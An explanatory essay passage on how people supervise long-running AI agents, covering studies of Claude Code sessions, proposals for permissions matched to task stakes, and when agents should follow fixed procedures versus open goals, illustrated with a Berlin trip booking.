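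*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This resembles the division of labour in calling a play, except that the agent may use a different method each time.

Users did better when they knew the subject. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Claude rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes, so some of this association may come from how it interprets conversations.

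### Supervising a day's work

Agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could not, so the error rates in the older user studies are out of date. Supervision has become harder in one respect, because a long task involves more actions than a person could sensibly approve, and a wrong assumption in the first ten minutes can spoil hours of work. Anthropic estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

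Tomašev and colleagues propose matching supervision to the task. They would divide a job until each part has a result that a test or a person can check. Routine, reversible actions would run under standing permissions. High-stakes actions would need permission when they arise, and that permission would expire with the task. The system could automatically reassign a reversible part that failed, but it would stop or call a person if the failed part was irreversible and important.

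They also argue that a fixed plan is not enough for long or uncertain tasks, because prices, resources and the user's wishes can change. The system should keep watching for these changes and revise the plan. To avoid approval fatigue, it should ask for more of the user's attention only when uncertainty or the stakes rise.

For the Berlin trip, the agent could compare timetables freely, book a refundable room under a standing permission, and ask before buying a fixed ticket. Checking each part of the job separately would not catch every error, because the train and the hotel could each pass even if their dates didn't match. Something also has to check the whole trip. Tomašev and colleagues proposed this framework but did not test it with users.

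### Which jobs suit goals and which suit procedures

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. A very capable agent can still follow a fixed procedure, and should do so for some jobs.

Open-ended goals are most useful when nobody foresaw the situation. A travel workflow may allow for cancelled trains but not for a client who moves the meeting to Hamburg the night before. An agent given the purpose of the trip can cancel the hotel and replan the trip. Goals also suit one-off jobs that do not justify writing a procedure, and jobs whose results are easy to check or undo. Most people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to gather information and leave the final decision to them.

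A fixed procedure is better than an open-ended goal for work that recurs, where mistakes could do serious damage, or that someone will later have to explain. A company that pays 500 employees every month benefits from using the same steps each time. It can test them before the first payday, teach them to new staff, and work out which step failed if a payment is wrong. Testing a fixed procedure also reveals more about the next run than testing an agent that might choose another method.

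Some jobs suit neither approach. Negotiating a contract in an unfamiliar market, for example, may have no established procedure, and a mistake may be hard to notice or reverse. In such cases, a person would do better to make the main decisions and use the agent for research.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so the two approaches can often be combined. The agent could be free to plan the Berlin trip but required to pay through a coded workflow that checks the traveller's name, the dates, the total and the cancellation terms. If the trip could no longer meet all the user's requirements, the agent would propose a new plan and state which requirement that plan would break.

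When Magentic-UI finishes a task, the user can have it turn the steps it took into a reusable plan, then edit that plan and run it again with new details. The Berlin trip could become a "client visit" play with the city, date and hotel left open. The user would need to check the play for details that were right only for Berlin, such as leaving the day before. Mozannar and colleagues did not study how people use saved plans.
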